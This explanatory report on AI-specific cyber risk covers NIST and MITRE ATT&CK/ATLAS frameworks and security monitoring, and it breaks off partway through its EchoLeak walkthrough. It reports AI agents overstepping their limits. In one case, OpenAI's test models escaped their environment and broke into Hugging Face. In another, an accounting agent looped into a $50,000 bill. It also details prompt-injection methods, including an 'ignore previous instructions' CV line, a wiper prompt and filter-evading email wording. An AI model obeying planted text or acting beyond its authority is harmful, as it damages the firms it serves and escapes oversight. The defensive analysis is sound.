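# Evaluating AI-Specific Cyber Risk with Threat Frameworks and Security Analytics

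## AI systems, cyber risk and threat frameworks: the basics

AI-specific cyber risk is the chance that using an AI system will lead to harm to computer systems or the people who depend on them. It covers attacks on AI systems, attacks using AI, and damage that an AI system does without anyone telling it to. Security teams address this risk with threat landscape frameworks and security analytics. A threat landscape framework is a published, structured list of the threats to a kind of system, which teams use to decide what to defend and monitor. Security analytics consist of records of system activity and the detection logic that analyzes them and raises alerts.

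Threat frameworks and security analytics both come from ordinary computer security, and most of their vocabulary applies to AI unchanged. However, the assumption that a programmer can permanently fix a flaw once it is found applies poorly to AI.

### An office assistant

Most of the terms are easier to follow with one example, an office assistant that a firm of 2,000 people gives its staff. The assistant is an agent, meaning a language model that has tools and carries out several steps towards a goal. It reads staff mail and files, searches, fetches web pages and sends email. The model only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, feeds it text, runs the functions it requests and returns the results. Each request is a tool call. When an employee asks for a summary of a supplier's latest offer, the model first requests a search of the mailbox. The harness runs the search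 and adds the results to the text so far, and the model continues from there, perhaps by requesting an attachment.

Each of the 2,000 employees makes 50 requests a day, so the assistant handles 100,000 requests a day. Each request draws in ten pieces of text, such as an email, part of a file or a web page, for a total of 1,000,000 a day. The firm and its numbers are invented, but the proportion is important. For every request an employee types, the assistant also reads ten texts from elsewhere, some of them written by strangers.

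### Threat, vulnerability, impact and risk

The definitions here follow the *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2012. A threat is any circumstance or event that could harm an organisation through an information system, whether by unauthorised access to information, its disclosure, alteration or destruction, or denial of service. The guide counts human error, hardware failure and natural disasters as threats, as well as deliberate attacks. A vulnerability is a weakness that a threat could exploit, in the system itself or in the procedures and controls around it. Impact is the size of the harm. Risk combines impact with likelihood, which the guide splits into the chance that somebody starts an attack within a given period and the chance that the attack, once started, does harm.

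Suppose a stranger emails an employee an invoice with a hidden line that tells the employee's AI assistant to forward the firm's latest contract. The email's arrival is a threat event. The vulnerability is that the model may act on text it was only meant to summarise, and the impact is the harm from losing the contract. If the firm removed the assistant's ability to send anything out, the model would be just as vulnerable, but the email would pose far less risk. NIST similarly notes that a stand-alone computer is less likely to suffer a network attack because it has no outside connection.

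In most large organisations, a security operations team is responsible for detecting intrusions and data theft. The team relies on telemetry, the records that systems produce about their activity, such as who logged in and from where, which program opened which file, and how much data a server sent to which address. Nobody can read all of it, so the team writes analytics, which are detection rules that check the telemetry and raise an alert when a record matches. An analyst then examines the alert and related records to decide whether the activity is malicious. A burst of file reads at midnight may be the backup job, in which case the analyst closes the alert and perhaps adjusts the rule. If the reads came from a stolen account, the team locks the account, works out what the intruder took and fixes the security gap.

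The terms event, alert and incident describe successive stages of security monitoring. The *Glossary* on the IT pages of Australia's University of Divinity defines an event as an occurrence that may point to a breach or a failed safeguard, and an alert as a notification that something has departed from normal behaviour. It defines an incident as an event or series of events that is significantly likely to disrupt the organisation and calls for corrective action. Its definition of an alert is a little narrow, since many analytics look for a known bad pattern without modelling normal behaviour. Most events never become incidents, and the security team spends much of its day finding out which ones do.

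### The parts an attacker can reach

The office assistant has at least eight points of attack. Three belong to the model. The first is its training data, the texts and examples the developer used to make it. The second is its weights, which are the numbers that training produced, and anyone who copies them has the model. The third is its interface, the chat window or programming interface through which users send text and receive answers.

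The other five come from how the firm uses the model. The retrieved documents are the million items a day. Memory holds the notes the assistant keeps between sessions, so a sentence planted there can outlast the conversation in which it arrived. The tools are the functions the harness will run on request, and the credentials are the passwords and keys it uses to open mailboxes and file stores. The fifth is the set of software packages and ready-made models that the engineers built the assistant from, most of them made outside the firm.

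Some of the weaknesses in this list are not specific to AI. *Cyber security risks to artificial intelligence* (2024), an assessment commissioned by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), classes a vulnerability as an AI vulnerability if it arises only because the system contains AI, and as a software vulnerability if it would persist without the AI. By this test, a mailbox key that an engineer has left in a public code repository is a software vulnerability, while the hidden line in the invoice is an AI vulnerability. The test is somewhat harder to apply to agents. Leaking the key is an ordinary mistake, but a single program holds keys to 2,000 mailboxes only because the firm wanted an AI assistant.

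Ordinary security flaws also affect AI products. The security company Sophos cites a March 2023 case in which a misconfigured data store behind ChatGPT led a web server to expose private data, without anyone having to trick the model.

### The main kinds of attack

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sets out NIST's taxonomy of attacks that exploit how machine learning works. A few of its classes come up very often.

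Evasion means altering an input so that a trained model gets it wrong, usually while the input still looks normal to a person. Sophos cites researchers who put small pieces of tape on stop signs and caused errors in the image recognition models used in self-driving cars. Spammers do the same with text when they reword a message until it passes the filter.

In data poisoning, an attacker inserts or changes some of the examples a model learns from during training. These can make up a tiny share of the data, about 0.001%, or one example in 100,000, according to a slide presentation by Vassilev. Developers who collect training text from the open web are especially exposed because anyone can publish there.

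In model extraction, an attacker sends a model many queries and uses the answers to learn how it works or to build a copy. According to Vassilev and colleagues, this method cannot produce an exact copy, and even a functionally equivalent one is computationally hard to obtain in general, but a copy that performs about as well can still be quite useful to an attacker. Extraction is often a first step toward other attacks, which become stronger once the attacker knows the model's internals.

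Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its deployer's. In a direct injection, the attacker is a user who types the text in. For example, an employee might type a prompt that gets an office assistant to break its rules and show files it should withhold.

A prompt injection is indirect when the injected text arrives in a document, a web page or a tool result, so the attacker doesn't need access to the system. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes recruitment software that uses a model to score CVs. One candidate hides a line in his CV that tells the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve him for interview. An invoice with a hidden instruction is the same kind of attack.

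In a supply-chain compromise, the attacker tampers with a software package, dataset or ready-made model before the firm downloads it, so the firm brings the attack into its own systems. Sophos describes publicly available models that answer most prompts normally and misbehave only when a certain keyword appears, which makes them hard to detect through testing.

For the office assistant, indirect injection deserves the most attention. The firm did not train the model and has little influence over its weights, but it feeds the model a million texts a day from sources it does not control.

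### Why a model cannot keep instructions and data apart

SQL injection is an older attack that has a proper fix, the parameterised query. The attacker types database commands into a web form that expects, say, a surname. A careless program inserts this input into the middle of a command and sends the result to the database, which runs all of it. With a parameterised query, the programmer writes the command in advance with a placeholder for the surname, and the program sends the surname separately. The database engine then treats the input as a value, whatever characters it contains. David C writes that SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010 and are now rare on websites.

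A language model has no such gap. The harness joins the firm's standing instructions, the employee's request and the ten retrieved items into one long text. The model reads this text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and repeatedly computes which token is likely to come next. Both the firm's instructions and every sentence in the invoice influence that calculation. Developers can label the parts, for example by wrapping outside text in tags, but the labels are more tokens in the same sequence, so they change the probabilities of different outputs without ruling any out.

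Vassilev and colleagues call prompt injection similar to SQL injection because data and instructions travel in one channel in both. David C describes the same cause but considers the comparison dangerous, because a web developer who hears it will look for an equivalent of the parameterised query. Neither source claims to have a cure. The comparison explains how the attack gets in, but it misleads anyone who uses it as a guide to fixing the flaw.

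Developers instead rely on measures that lower the odds of a successful attack. They train models to give the deployer's instructions priority, mark outside text as data, and run detectors over incoming items. Blocking known phrases does little because an attacker can keep rewording an instruction. Vassilev and colleagues add a theoretical reason for caution, which is that widely used machine-learning algorithms lack the kind of proofs that modern cryptography often relies on to show a method is secure under stated conditions. Without such proofs, developers adopt a defence because it seems to work in practice. Researchers have also begun to publish results on what common defences cannot achieve.

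Testing a model therefore provides only statistical assurance. A tester can confirm that a parameterised query has closed an SQL injection vulnerability, but for a model can report only how many of, say, a thousand trial attacks succeeded. That figure varies between runs because the same input can produce different outputs. An opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine also concludes that assurance is statistical, and warns that the uncertainty around such figures is large.

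A defence that stops most attacks can still be weak against an attacker who keeps trying. Suppose the office assistant resists 99 of every 100 injection attempts. An attacker who sends 100 different emails has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of getting at least one through, and with 300 emails the chance is 95%. This calculation assumes that each attempt is independent, which overstates the strength of the defence, because a real attacker studies the failures and changes the approach. Long before language models, NIST used the term "threat shifting" for the way adversaries change their timing, target or method to get round a safeguard.

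The statistical limit applies to the model but not to the harness. If the harness blocks mail to addresses outside the firm, that rule holds whatever text the model produces. David C therefore puts most emphasis on fixed, non-AI limits on what the system can do. He also cites a rule of thumb from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. Applied strictly, the rule would stop the office assistant from opening internal files or sending mail once it had read a message from a stranger. That would block the invoice attack, but it would also remove much of what the firm bought the assistant to do. Most firms will probably settle for a looser rule and rely on monitoring for the remaining risk.

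### Tactics and techniques

Monitoring requires a list of things to look for, and the best-known list in computer security is MITRE ATT&CK, a knowledge base of adversary behaviour drawn from real-world observations (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, *MITRE ATT&CK*, 2018). MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, began it in 2013 for a project on detection. The project's researchers wanted to know whether analytics run on telemetry from individual computers could reveal intruders already inside a Windows network (MITRE, *Frequently Asked Questions*). To test that, they needed an agreed description of what intruders do.

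The description has several levels. A tactic is the attacker's aim at one stage of an attack. A technique is a way of achieving that aim, and has its own identifier. For an intruder who wants passwords, the tactic is credential access, and one technique is to dump the credentials that the operating system stores. A sub-technique narrows this down to a particular place, such as the secrets that Windows keeps for its Local Security Authority. The lowest level is the procedure, which is what a given attacker did, for instance using the scripting tool PowerShell to inject code into the Windows login process and scrape passwords from its memory. A procedure can involve several techniques, and this one combines scripting, code injection and credential dumping.

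People usually draw ATT&CK as a matrix, with tactics as column headings and techniques underneath. An intruder may skip tactics or return to them, and MITRE contrasts this with Lockheed Martin's Cyber Kill Chain, which puts an attack into ordered phases. The part of ATT&CK that covers company networks and cloud services held 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques in version 20, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for October. According to the *Updates* (2026) for April, MITRE split the tactic Defense Evasion into Stealth and Defense Impairment that month, so a team that had sorted its analytics under the old heading had to sort them again.

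ATT&CK draws mainly on public incident reports and threat intelligence, and MITRE acknowledges that its staff cannot review all of them. An entry shows that someone has seen or demonstrated a behaviour, but not how often it occurs. An attack that no victim has made public may have no entry.

Strom and colleagues meant their paper partly as a guide for people who want to build similar knowledge bases for other technologies. MITRE's ATLAS, a matrix of attacks on AI systems, uses the same layout of tactics and techniques but includes AI-specific entries such as prompt injection. In the invoice example, the attacker's aim is to get a contract out of the firm, the technique is an instruction planted in a document that the assistant will read, and the procedure is white text on the last page of one particular PDF. A team that writes its analytic for the white text will miss an attacker who uses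 a footnote instead. Writing it for the technique gives the team a better chance, but it then has to find some trace that planted instructions leave in the telemetry however the attacker words or hides them.

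## Risks to AI systems and risks from AI systems

A planted instruction can leave evidence of an attack on an AI assistant in the text the assistant reads, and evidence of damage done by the assistant in the actions it then takes. Different people in a firm are often responsible for these two risks.

### The two directions

A risk to AI is the chance that an attack on an AI system, or on the components used to build it, such as training data or software packages, causes harm. A risk from AI is the chance that an attacker uses an AI system to cause harm, or that the system acts harmfully without anyone telling it to. One event can meet both definitions, because the first depends on what is attacked and the second on what causes the harm.

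A thief who copies the office assistant's access key and runs his own work on the firm's account is attacking an AI system, but the model does nothing harmful. A fraudster who has a model write a convincing email to the accounts department is using AI in an attack, and could do so even if the firm had no AI. The invoice with the hidden line involves both a risk to the AI system and a risk from it, because the attacker first subverts the assistant and the assistant then sends out the contract.

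Risk from AI also includes cases with no attacker, in which an AI agent does harm that nobody asked for. Agents nearly always have a task from somebody, so the test is whether anyone told them to do the harmful act. For example, an employee might ask an AI assistant to clear out old mail and, without being told to, it might delete correspondence that the firm is legally obliged to keep. If the employee wanted that correspondence gone before an audit, however, the employee is an attacker using an AI tool, even though the mailbox looks the same afterwards.

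To be usable, the definition must also require that a model's output help cause the harm. Otherwise, a criminal storing stolen files with an AI company would count as a risk from AI.

### SesameOp and LAMEHUG

In July 2025, Microsoft's incident responders investigated a break-in in which intruders had been inside the network for several months. The responders found a backdoor, a program that gives intruders continuing access, and named it SesameOp. Most backdoors receive commands from a server that the attacker controls, which defenders can block once they know its address. SesameOp receives them through OpenAI's Assistants API, an interface that developers use to build custom assistants and exchange messages with them.

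Microsoft (2025) reports that the backdoor logs in with a key to the attackers' OpenAI account and reads the list of assistants there. The attackers use each assistant's description field as a signal, where "SLEEP" means wait and "Payload" means that an encrypted command is ready. The backdoor decrypts the command, runs it on the victim's machine and posts the encrypted output as a message marked "Result". No model runs at any point, and Microsoft found no vulnerability in OpenAI's service.

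The attackers behind SesameOp targeted an ordinary Windows network, did the harm with ordinary malware, and wanted long-term access for espionage. They used OpenAI's interface only to pass messages. SesameOp does not meet the condition about model output, so it is neither a risk to AI nor a risk from AI in the sense used here, even though OpenAI names appear throughout its code.

SesameOp still matters to a firm with an office assistant, because traffic to a model provider looks normal there. The assistant's logs would contain nothing about SesameOp, but the team that monitors computers and network traffic could find it. Microsoft offers them a search that counts connections to OpenAI's address by the program that opened them. Thousands of connections from the assistant's harness are expected, but a few from a programming utility that has no reason to contact OpenAI are worth investigating.

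LAMEHUG does use a model. Ukraine's Computer Emergency Response Team, CERT-UA, found it in the same month in emails sent to government bodies. According to Security Affairs' *LameHug*, the attackers sent the emails from a compromised account and attached a ZIP file disguised as a ministry document. The malware in the file contains fixed, plain-language descriptions of its tasks. It sends them to Qwen 2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an openly available coding model, through the interface of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. The model returns Windows commands, which the malware runs to gather information about the machine and steal documents.

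The LAMEHUG malware is an example of a risk from AI in which an attacker uses a model without attacking it. The model answered what looked like a coding question. CERT-UA linked the activity to APT28, a Russian state-backed group, with only moderate confidence. MITRE's *LAMEHUG* (2026), the malware's entry in ATT&CK, omits that qualifier from its summary.

How much the model added is less clear. The March 2026 edition of *AI risk and resilience*, a report by Google's incident response business, Mandiant, calls it the first malware seen querying a language model in live operations. Mandiant argues that commands generated on the spot help malware evade tools that look for known patterns. But the attackers could have written these commands themselves, and the malware's behaviour when it runs them is still recognisable. *Analytics Story*, by the security monitoring company Splunk, suggests looking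 for bursts of system-survey commands, bulk copying of files into one folder, and traffic to Hugging Face from machines that normally have none. The team that protects staff computers would see all of this without knowing anything about language models. Attackers have since given models much more to do, as in the GTG-1002 espionage campaign, where the model's contribution is easier to see.

### The Amazon Q extension

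Amazon Q Developer is a coding assistant available as an extension for the editor Visual Studio Code. In July 2025, an intruder obtained an access token with more permissions than it should have had, according to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025). The intruder used the token to add malicious code to the extension's public repository, and Amazon's release process automatically included the code in version 1.84.0.

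The code included a prompt for the customer's own assistant. AWSInsider's *Formatting Flaw Foils Attempted Prompt Injection on Amazon Q* (2025) reports that the prompt told the assistant to delete local files, cloud storage, running servers and user accounts, and described this as cleanup. AWS found that a syntax error had stopped the code from running and that no customer's systems had changed. SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025) notes that the extension had more than 964,000 installs, though that number covers its whole history, not just the people who received the bad version.

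The intruder's aim is uncertain. *Hacker Exposes Amazon Q Security Flaws Using Covert Code* (Johnivan, 2025) describes it as a warning about the product's security, but this is hard to check because code deliberately written to fail would look the same as an attack that failed by mistake.

The Amazon Q incident involved both a risk to an AI system and a risk from one. The intruder attacked an AI product through its supply chain, and any harm would have come from an AI agent using its owner's permissions. Two teams each held part of the evidence. At Amazon, the people who look after code repositories and build systems could see an unexpected change to the source, but the repository would not have shown what the assistant did with the inserted instruction. At a customer, the cloud team would have seen a developer's account deleting servers, but its log would not have shown where the instruction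 came from.

### The accounting agent

Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* describes a case study with no attacker, taken from a later Mandiant report. An accounting agent got stuck in a loop and made more than 15,000 expensive API calls in under an hour, running up about $50,000 in cloud charges and disrupting live business transactions.

*One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) is a secondary account that gives more background. The agent reconciled ledger anomalies for a financial-services company and could read and write to the billing databases. It came across a corrupted empty value, and the tool it called to format the record failed. An ordinary program would probably have stopped with an error, but the agent kept trying to correct the record, and each attempt cost money.

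This is a risk from AI that nobody intended, and it fits badly into frameworks written to describe attackers. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) defines 16 tactics, and every definition begins with what "the adversary" is trying to do. A team that logs only incidents with a matching tactic would not log the one involving the accounting agent.

The security team might not hear about the incident, because finance would see the bill and operations staff would see the failed transactions. In TechRadar's *Cloud and AI bills looking a bit high?*, Jyotika Singh, a researcher at the security company Forcepoint, says security teams rarely watch cloud billing and finance rarely reviews how agents work.

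Security teams have good reason to start watching the bills, because theft causes the same spike. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills of up to $1 million* (2026) describes criminals who steal access to a company's AI models and resell it. In one case, a thief made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours and left the victim with a bill of nearly $1 million. That is about four times the accounting agent's hourly rate, but security teams can't tell from the number of calls whether a thief or a bad record caused them.

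An attacker can also provoke a runaway loop. Forcepoint simulated this with a research agent that read a poisoned source offering endless related topics. SC Media's *Simulation highlights OWASP LLM Top 10 risk of unbounded consumption* reports that the agent made 500 tool calls before it hit the demonstration's cap, while an agent with proper limits made one. Forcepoint had not seen this particular attack in the real world.

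An alert on the rate of calls could catch all three cases, but each needs a different response. The team has to revoke a key after a theft and remove a poisoned source. In the accounting agent's case, somebody has to repair a record and set a spending limit. Whether the risk is to the AI system or from it therefore matters most after the alert, when the analyst has to find out what happened.

AI agents often cause harm without an outside attacker. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* reviewed more than 7,200 publicly reported incidents from September 2023 to May 2026 and verified 344 cases of damage by agents at companies. In 188 of them, or 55%, no outside attacker was involved. Cyera sells data security, and companies have reason not to disclose such accidents, so the share is a rough guide at best. The study's breakdown by type of damage is less reliable, because it puts financial harm at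 19 incidents in the text and 10 in a chart, though deletion of data or code is the largest type of real-world damage in both.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of its production infrastructure. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruder accessed some internal datasets and several credentials, but that the company found no sign of tampering with the public models or datasets. The company reported the intrusion to law enforcement. It did not know who was responsible or which model the agents ran on.

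Five days later OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the agents were its own. It had been testing how well several models could carry out cyberattacks, and had reduced their tendency to refuse such work for the test. The models got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's account at the time, they were looking for solutions to the test problems.

For its test, OpenAI asked the models to find and exploit weaknesses, but nobody asked them to attack Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that the models had no malicious intent, and a Hugging Face employee who worked on the investigation agreed that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". A model's intent is difficult to establish from its logs, but the classification does not depend on it. The case falls under risk from AI with no attacker because no person ordered the attack.

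For Hugging Face, though, it was an attack on a company that hosts AI systems, and it began with a malicious dataset. Whether this also counts as a risk to AI depends on whether the "someone" in the definition has to be a person. The defenders had to close the entry point, rebuild machines and replace credentials whether or not the attacker was a person.

Both companies' security teams detected part of the intrusion. At Hugging Face, a language model that sorts security alerts connected several signals that pointed to a break-in, and the team then analysed a log of more than 17,000 actions by the intruder. OpenAI's team noticed unusual activity internally. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* advised readers to treat OpenAI's account sceptically, because a story about a dangerously capable model is also good marketing. That caution is reasonable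 for claims about the model's capability, but Hugging Face had described the intrusion before OpenAI did, so the evidence that it happened does not depend on OpenAI's account.

OpenAI's technical report in August traced the behaviour to May, more than two months before the intrusion, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, so there may have been an earlier chance to notice it. The company concluded that the failure was as much one of alignment (whether a model does what its developers intend) as of security. If so, researchers who study how models behave in training were best placed to foresee it, and most security teams have no such researchers.

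### How NIST divides the field

NIST uses three areas rather than the two directions used in this section. Its Cyber AI Profile (IR 8596) adapts the Cybersecurity Framework to AI. The framework is a general list of results a security programme should achieve, grouped under the functions govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. NIST (2025) presented an early version of the three areas at a workshop in April 2025, and calls them Secure, Defend and Thwart in the preliminary draft that followed in December.

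SiliconANGLE (2025) describes Secure as covering weaknesses in models, data pipelines, infrastructure and the points where AI connects to other systems. It describes Thwart as covering attackers who use AI to scale up, automate or hide their work, and Defend as covering a company's use of AI in its own security operations, including the risks of doing so. Hugging Face met one of these risks in July 2026, when its staff tried to analyse the intruder's log with commercial models and the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The staff switched to a model they could run on their own machines.

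The profile's Secure area corresponds fairly well to risk to AI, and its Thwart area to the use of AI by attackers. Harm without an attacker, such as that caused by the runaway accounting agent, has no area of its own. Secure fits it better than Thwart, because the 2025 workshop described Secure as covering risks that arise when organisations use AI. Thwart's full title limits it to AI-enabled cyberattacks, although a NIST slide describes it more broadly as protecting the enterprise from AI. A team that follows the profile would therefore put the agent in the same area as prompt injection and a different area from LAMEHUG. That seems sensible, since the engineers who run an agent can limit both its spending and its exposure to planted text.

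The profile is still a draft. NIST took comments until 30 January 2026 and held three online working sessions in April and May. The project page, now called NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, lists its status as reviewing comments and links to the preliminary draft but no final version. "SI" stands for super intelligence. The page uses the term for generative models that produce text and images, so the new name does not appear to change the subject to future systems. The draft keeps "Artificial Intelligence" in its title. The profile is separate from the guidance that NIST, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued in October 2026.

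### One framework or several

A firm could keep separate lists for attacks on its AI, attacks that use AI, and accidents, or it could put them all in a single framework. The five cases give some support to both arrangements.

| Case | Target | What did the harm | Who intended it | Who would see it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SesameOp | A company network | Ordinary malware | Spies | Computer and network monitoring |
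| LAMEHUG | Ukrainian officials' computers | Malware running a model's commands | Probably APT28 | Computer and network monitoring |
| Amazon Q | A coding assistant and its users | None done; the assistant would have deleted data | An intruder, motive disputed | Amazon's build team; customers' cloud teams |
| Accounting agent | None | The agent | Nobody | Finance and operations |
| Hugging Face | A host of AI models and data | AI agents under test | Nobody ordered it | Security teams at both companies |

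The best argument for a single framework is that one attack can involve both risks to AI systems and risks from them. In an assessment described by Help Net Security, Mandiant's testers showed how easily this happens in a company's own systems. They persuaded an internal assistant that it was taking part in an authorised security test and gave it a token for an outside code repository they controlled. The assistant then uploaded sensitive internal code to that repository. Network rules allowed the upload because the repository was on GitHub, an approved site. With two frameworks, one team might look for manipulative prompts and another for stolen code, and neither would see the whole attack. Analysts also often can't tell at first which kind of risk they are dealing with. Hugging Face spent at least five days dealing with an attacker it could not identify, and its first steps would have been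 much the same if the attacker had been a criminal gang.

People who prefer separate frameworks can point to the last column of the table, since the evidence is in different places and different people are responsible for the fixes. Defending against LAMEHUG requires better email filtering and monitoring of staff computers, which a company needs even if it has no AI of its own. The accounting agent needed a limit that would halt it, and Amazon needed a token with fewer permissions. Responsibility can be split even within one direction of risk. Mandiant's March report found that security teams may monitor an AI application but often have no say in how the rest of the business buys and adopts such tools.

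A long combined list can also distract. Mandiant describes a company whose leaders asked for protection against model theft and poisoned training data in an application that called an outside provider's model. The application had no model to steal or training data to poison. But separate frameworks would not have prevented this, because any list of risks to AI would include both threats. Before choosing a framework, the leaders needed to ask what models and data the company had.

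On balance, a single framework is better for detection, though repairs go better when ownership is separate. A firm can have both if each entry in the shared list records whether the risk is to or from the AI system, whether it requires an attacker, and who is responsible for the fix. Suppose an alert shows that the office assistant has emailed a contract to an outside address. The analyst checks what the assistant had read and what the employee had asked it to do. A hidden instruction in an invoice means the assistant was attacked, and the email team can search for other copies. A request from an employee who had no business sending the contract points to an insider. If the analyst finds neither, the engineers who run the assistant need to look for a fault. These checks are possible only if the harness recorded the employee's request and the texts the assistant read.

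## Techniques for attacking AI systems: the MITRE ATLAS matrix

MITRE ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems) is a matrix of attacks on AI systems. It gives security teams names for the steps in an attack, such as one that begins with a planted instruction and ends with a stolen contract. MITRE publishes the matrix as a website and as a data file that software can read. Release 2026.07 of the file, whose newest entries date from 31 July 2026, lists 16 tactics, 101 techniques and 77 sub-techniques, along with mitigations and case studies (MITRE, 2026).

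### How the matrix is organised

Fourteen of the tactics have counterparts in ATT&CK, and MITRE has adapted most of their definitions to AI. Lateral movement, for example, means spreading from one system to another inside a network. In ATLAS, MITRE adds that an intruder may move toward training pipelines, model repositories, or AI agents, which often have more permissions than an ordinary user account.

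The other two tactics, AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging, exist only in ATLAS. AI Model Access covers the ways an attacker gets to use or inspect a model. These range from full knowledge of the model's internals to use of a product that contains a model. Controlling the physical place where a model collects its data also counts, as when someone puts tape on a stop sign that a car's camera will see. Using a public service as intended may give an attacker enough access to attack a model, though it would hardly count as a step in an ordinary intrusion.

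AI Attack Staging covers preparing an attack on a particular model. An attacker might query the target many times, train a stand-in model on the answers, and then try inputs on the stand-in until one works. Most of this happens on the attacker's own computers, where the victim has no telemetry. MITRE warns that even checking the finished attack against the real model may take very few queries. Defenders can therefore look for the many queries used to build the stand-in, but they can't see the attacker testing inputs on it.

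ATLAS techniques match ATT&CK less closely than ATLAS tactics do. Only 28 of the 101 techniques link to an ATT&CK technique, and a team should check these links before relying on them to reuse its existing analytics. For instance, Exploitation for Credential Access and Exploitation for Defense Evasion both link to ATT&CK technique T1211. The tactics also differ, since the July ATLAS file still has a single Defense Evasion tactic, although MITRE split the ATT&CK tactic of the same name in two in April.

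Each technique has at least one platform label. "Enterprise" marks techniques that work against ordinary company systems, such as stealing passwords from a computer's memory. "Predictive AI" is for models that classify or score things, "generative AI" is for models that produce text or images, and "agentic AI" is for agents. The labels do little to shorten the list for the firm with the office assistant, because the agentic label applies to 65 techniques and nearly all the others have the enterprise label. Only three techniques have the predictive AI label alone, and the firm may need those too, because its spam filter is probably a predictive model.

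Not every mitigation suits every system. MITRE labels each one with a category, such as policy or technical, and the phases of a system's life in which it applies. Several have names beginning "Predictive AI", such as Predictive AI Ensembles, which combines models so that fooling one does not decide the result. These would not help the office assistant. Its engineers would start with guardrails, which check text and tool calls before the system acts on them, and with human approval for risky actions. Another mitigation, AML.M0024, covers logging.

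### Maturity

In the September 2025 release, MITRE introduced a maturity label that shows how strong the evidence is that a technique works. A feasible technique has worked in a research or academic setting. A demonstrated technique has worked against a realistic AI system when researchers or a red team (testers who play the attacker) tried it. A realized technique is one that an attacker has used in a real incident.

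ATLAS labels Cost Harvesting, in which an attacker deliberately drives up a victim's AI bill, as feasible, and LLM Prompt Self-Replication as demonstrated. In self-replication, the injected text makes a model repeat it in its output, so that other models read it too. In the example firm, an assistant might copy the text into an email to a colleague, whose own assistant would then read it.

ATLAS rates AI Agent Tool Poisoning as "realized," meaning that it has been used in real attacks. The attacker publishes a tool that does its advertised job but also does something harmful. MITRE gives the example of an email tool that sends each message as requested but adds the attacker as a hidden recipient, and cites a real case in which a poisoned connector for the email service Postmark stole users' messages. The attack works even if the model follows no malicious instructions, because the harmful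 behavior is in the tool's code.

Of the 101 techniques, 45 are realized, 51 demonstrated and only five feasible. Techniques that apply only to agents are the newest part of the matrix and have less evidence from real attacks. Four of these 12 are realized, compared with 17 of the 32 that apply only to enterprise systems. We would expect this gap even if agents were easier to attack, because criminals have had decades to attack ordinary networks and only a few years to attack agents.

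Some labels also seem out of date. MITRE labels Deepfake-Assisted Phishing "feasible," the lowest level, although it reports in its description of the technique that attackers have impersonated executives and caused businesses significant losses. One of its references covers a fraud that reportedly cost the engineering firm Arup $25 million.

This matters more now that the label is used to set priorities. MITRE (2026) announced in May that website visitors could filter the matrix by maturity to separate emerging threats from mature ones. If the firm's security team keeps only the realized entries, it will keep prompt injection as a whole but lose the indirect form and the technique for getting planted text into a mailbox, which are both only demonstrated. The team could therefore drop the attack its assistant is most exposed to. It would be safer to use the label to decide which of the relevant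 techniques to work on first.

### Growth since 2020

MITRE dates the collection to October 2020, when it was called the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix. MITRE (2021) launched the ATLAS website in June 2021 and took 14 of its 16 tactics from ATT&CK. The matrix then grew slowly until autumn 2025, when MITRE and the agent security company Zenity added a group of techniques for attacking agents, including planting instructions in an agent's memory, changing its configuration and using its tools to send data out. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* counts 14 new techniques. That figure evidently includes sub-techniques, since the July file lists seven techniques and seven sub-techniques with the creation date 30 September 2025.

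| Release | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | 16 | 30 | 17 |
| September 2025 | 15 | 66 | 46 |
| July 2026 | 16 | 101 | 77 |

According to Vectra AI, ATLAS had 84 techniques in November 2025, a month after MITRE created the current lateral movement tactic. By May 2026, MITRE had moved to monthly releases and made it easier for outsiders to submit techniques and case studies. The project behind this work includes banks and industrial companies such as Siemens. MITRE has also investigated individual products, including the agent OpenClaw, and Sundar (2026) published the OpenClaw investigation in February.

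The number of techniques rose by 36 in the four years to September 2025 and by 35 in the next ten months, but these increases don't measure how fast the threat is growing. Of the 28 techniques with creation dates from October 2025 onwards, ten have ATT&CK counterparts, and some of them, such as dumping passwords from an operating system, are much older than language models. MITRE added them because intruders can use them to reach AI systems. The more frequent releases and the easier submissions would also have raised the count without any change in what attackers do.

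### EchoLeak step by step

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions by searching their mail, files and chats. Aim Labs, Aim Security's research team, found the flaw and disclosed it in June 2025. Microsoft had already fixed it on its own servers and said that no customers had been affected.

The attack started with an ordinary email from outside the company. Microsoft had a filter to catch instructions aimed at an AI, so the researchers worded theirs as if they were writing to the human recipient. They also designed the email to turn up in many searches, for example by covering subjects an employee was likely to ask about.

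The email then stayed in the mailbox. Copilot uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a store of documents and adds the results to the text the model reads. When the employee asked a question on one of those subjects, the search returned the attacker's email along with internal documents. The model followed the planted instructions and picked out the most sensitive information in the text it was reading.

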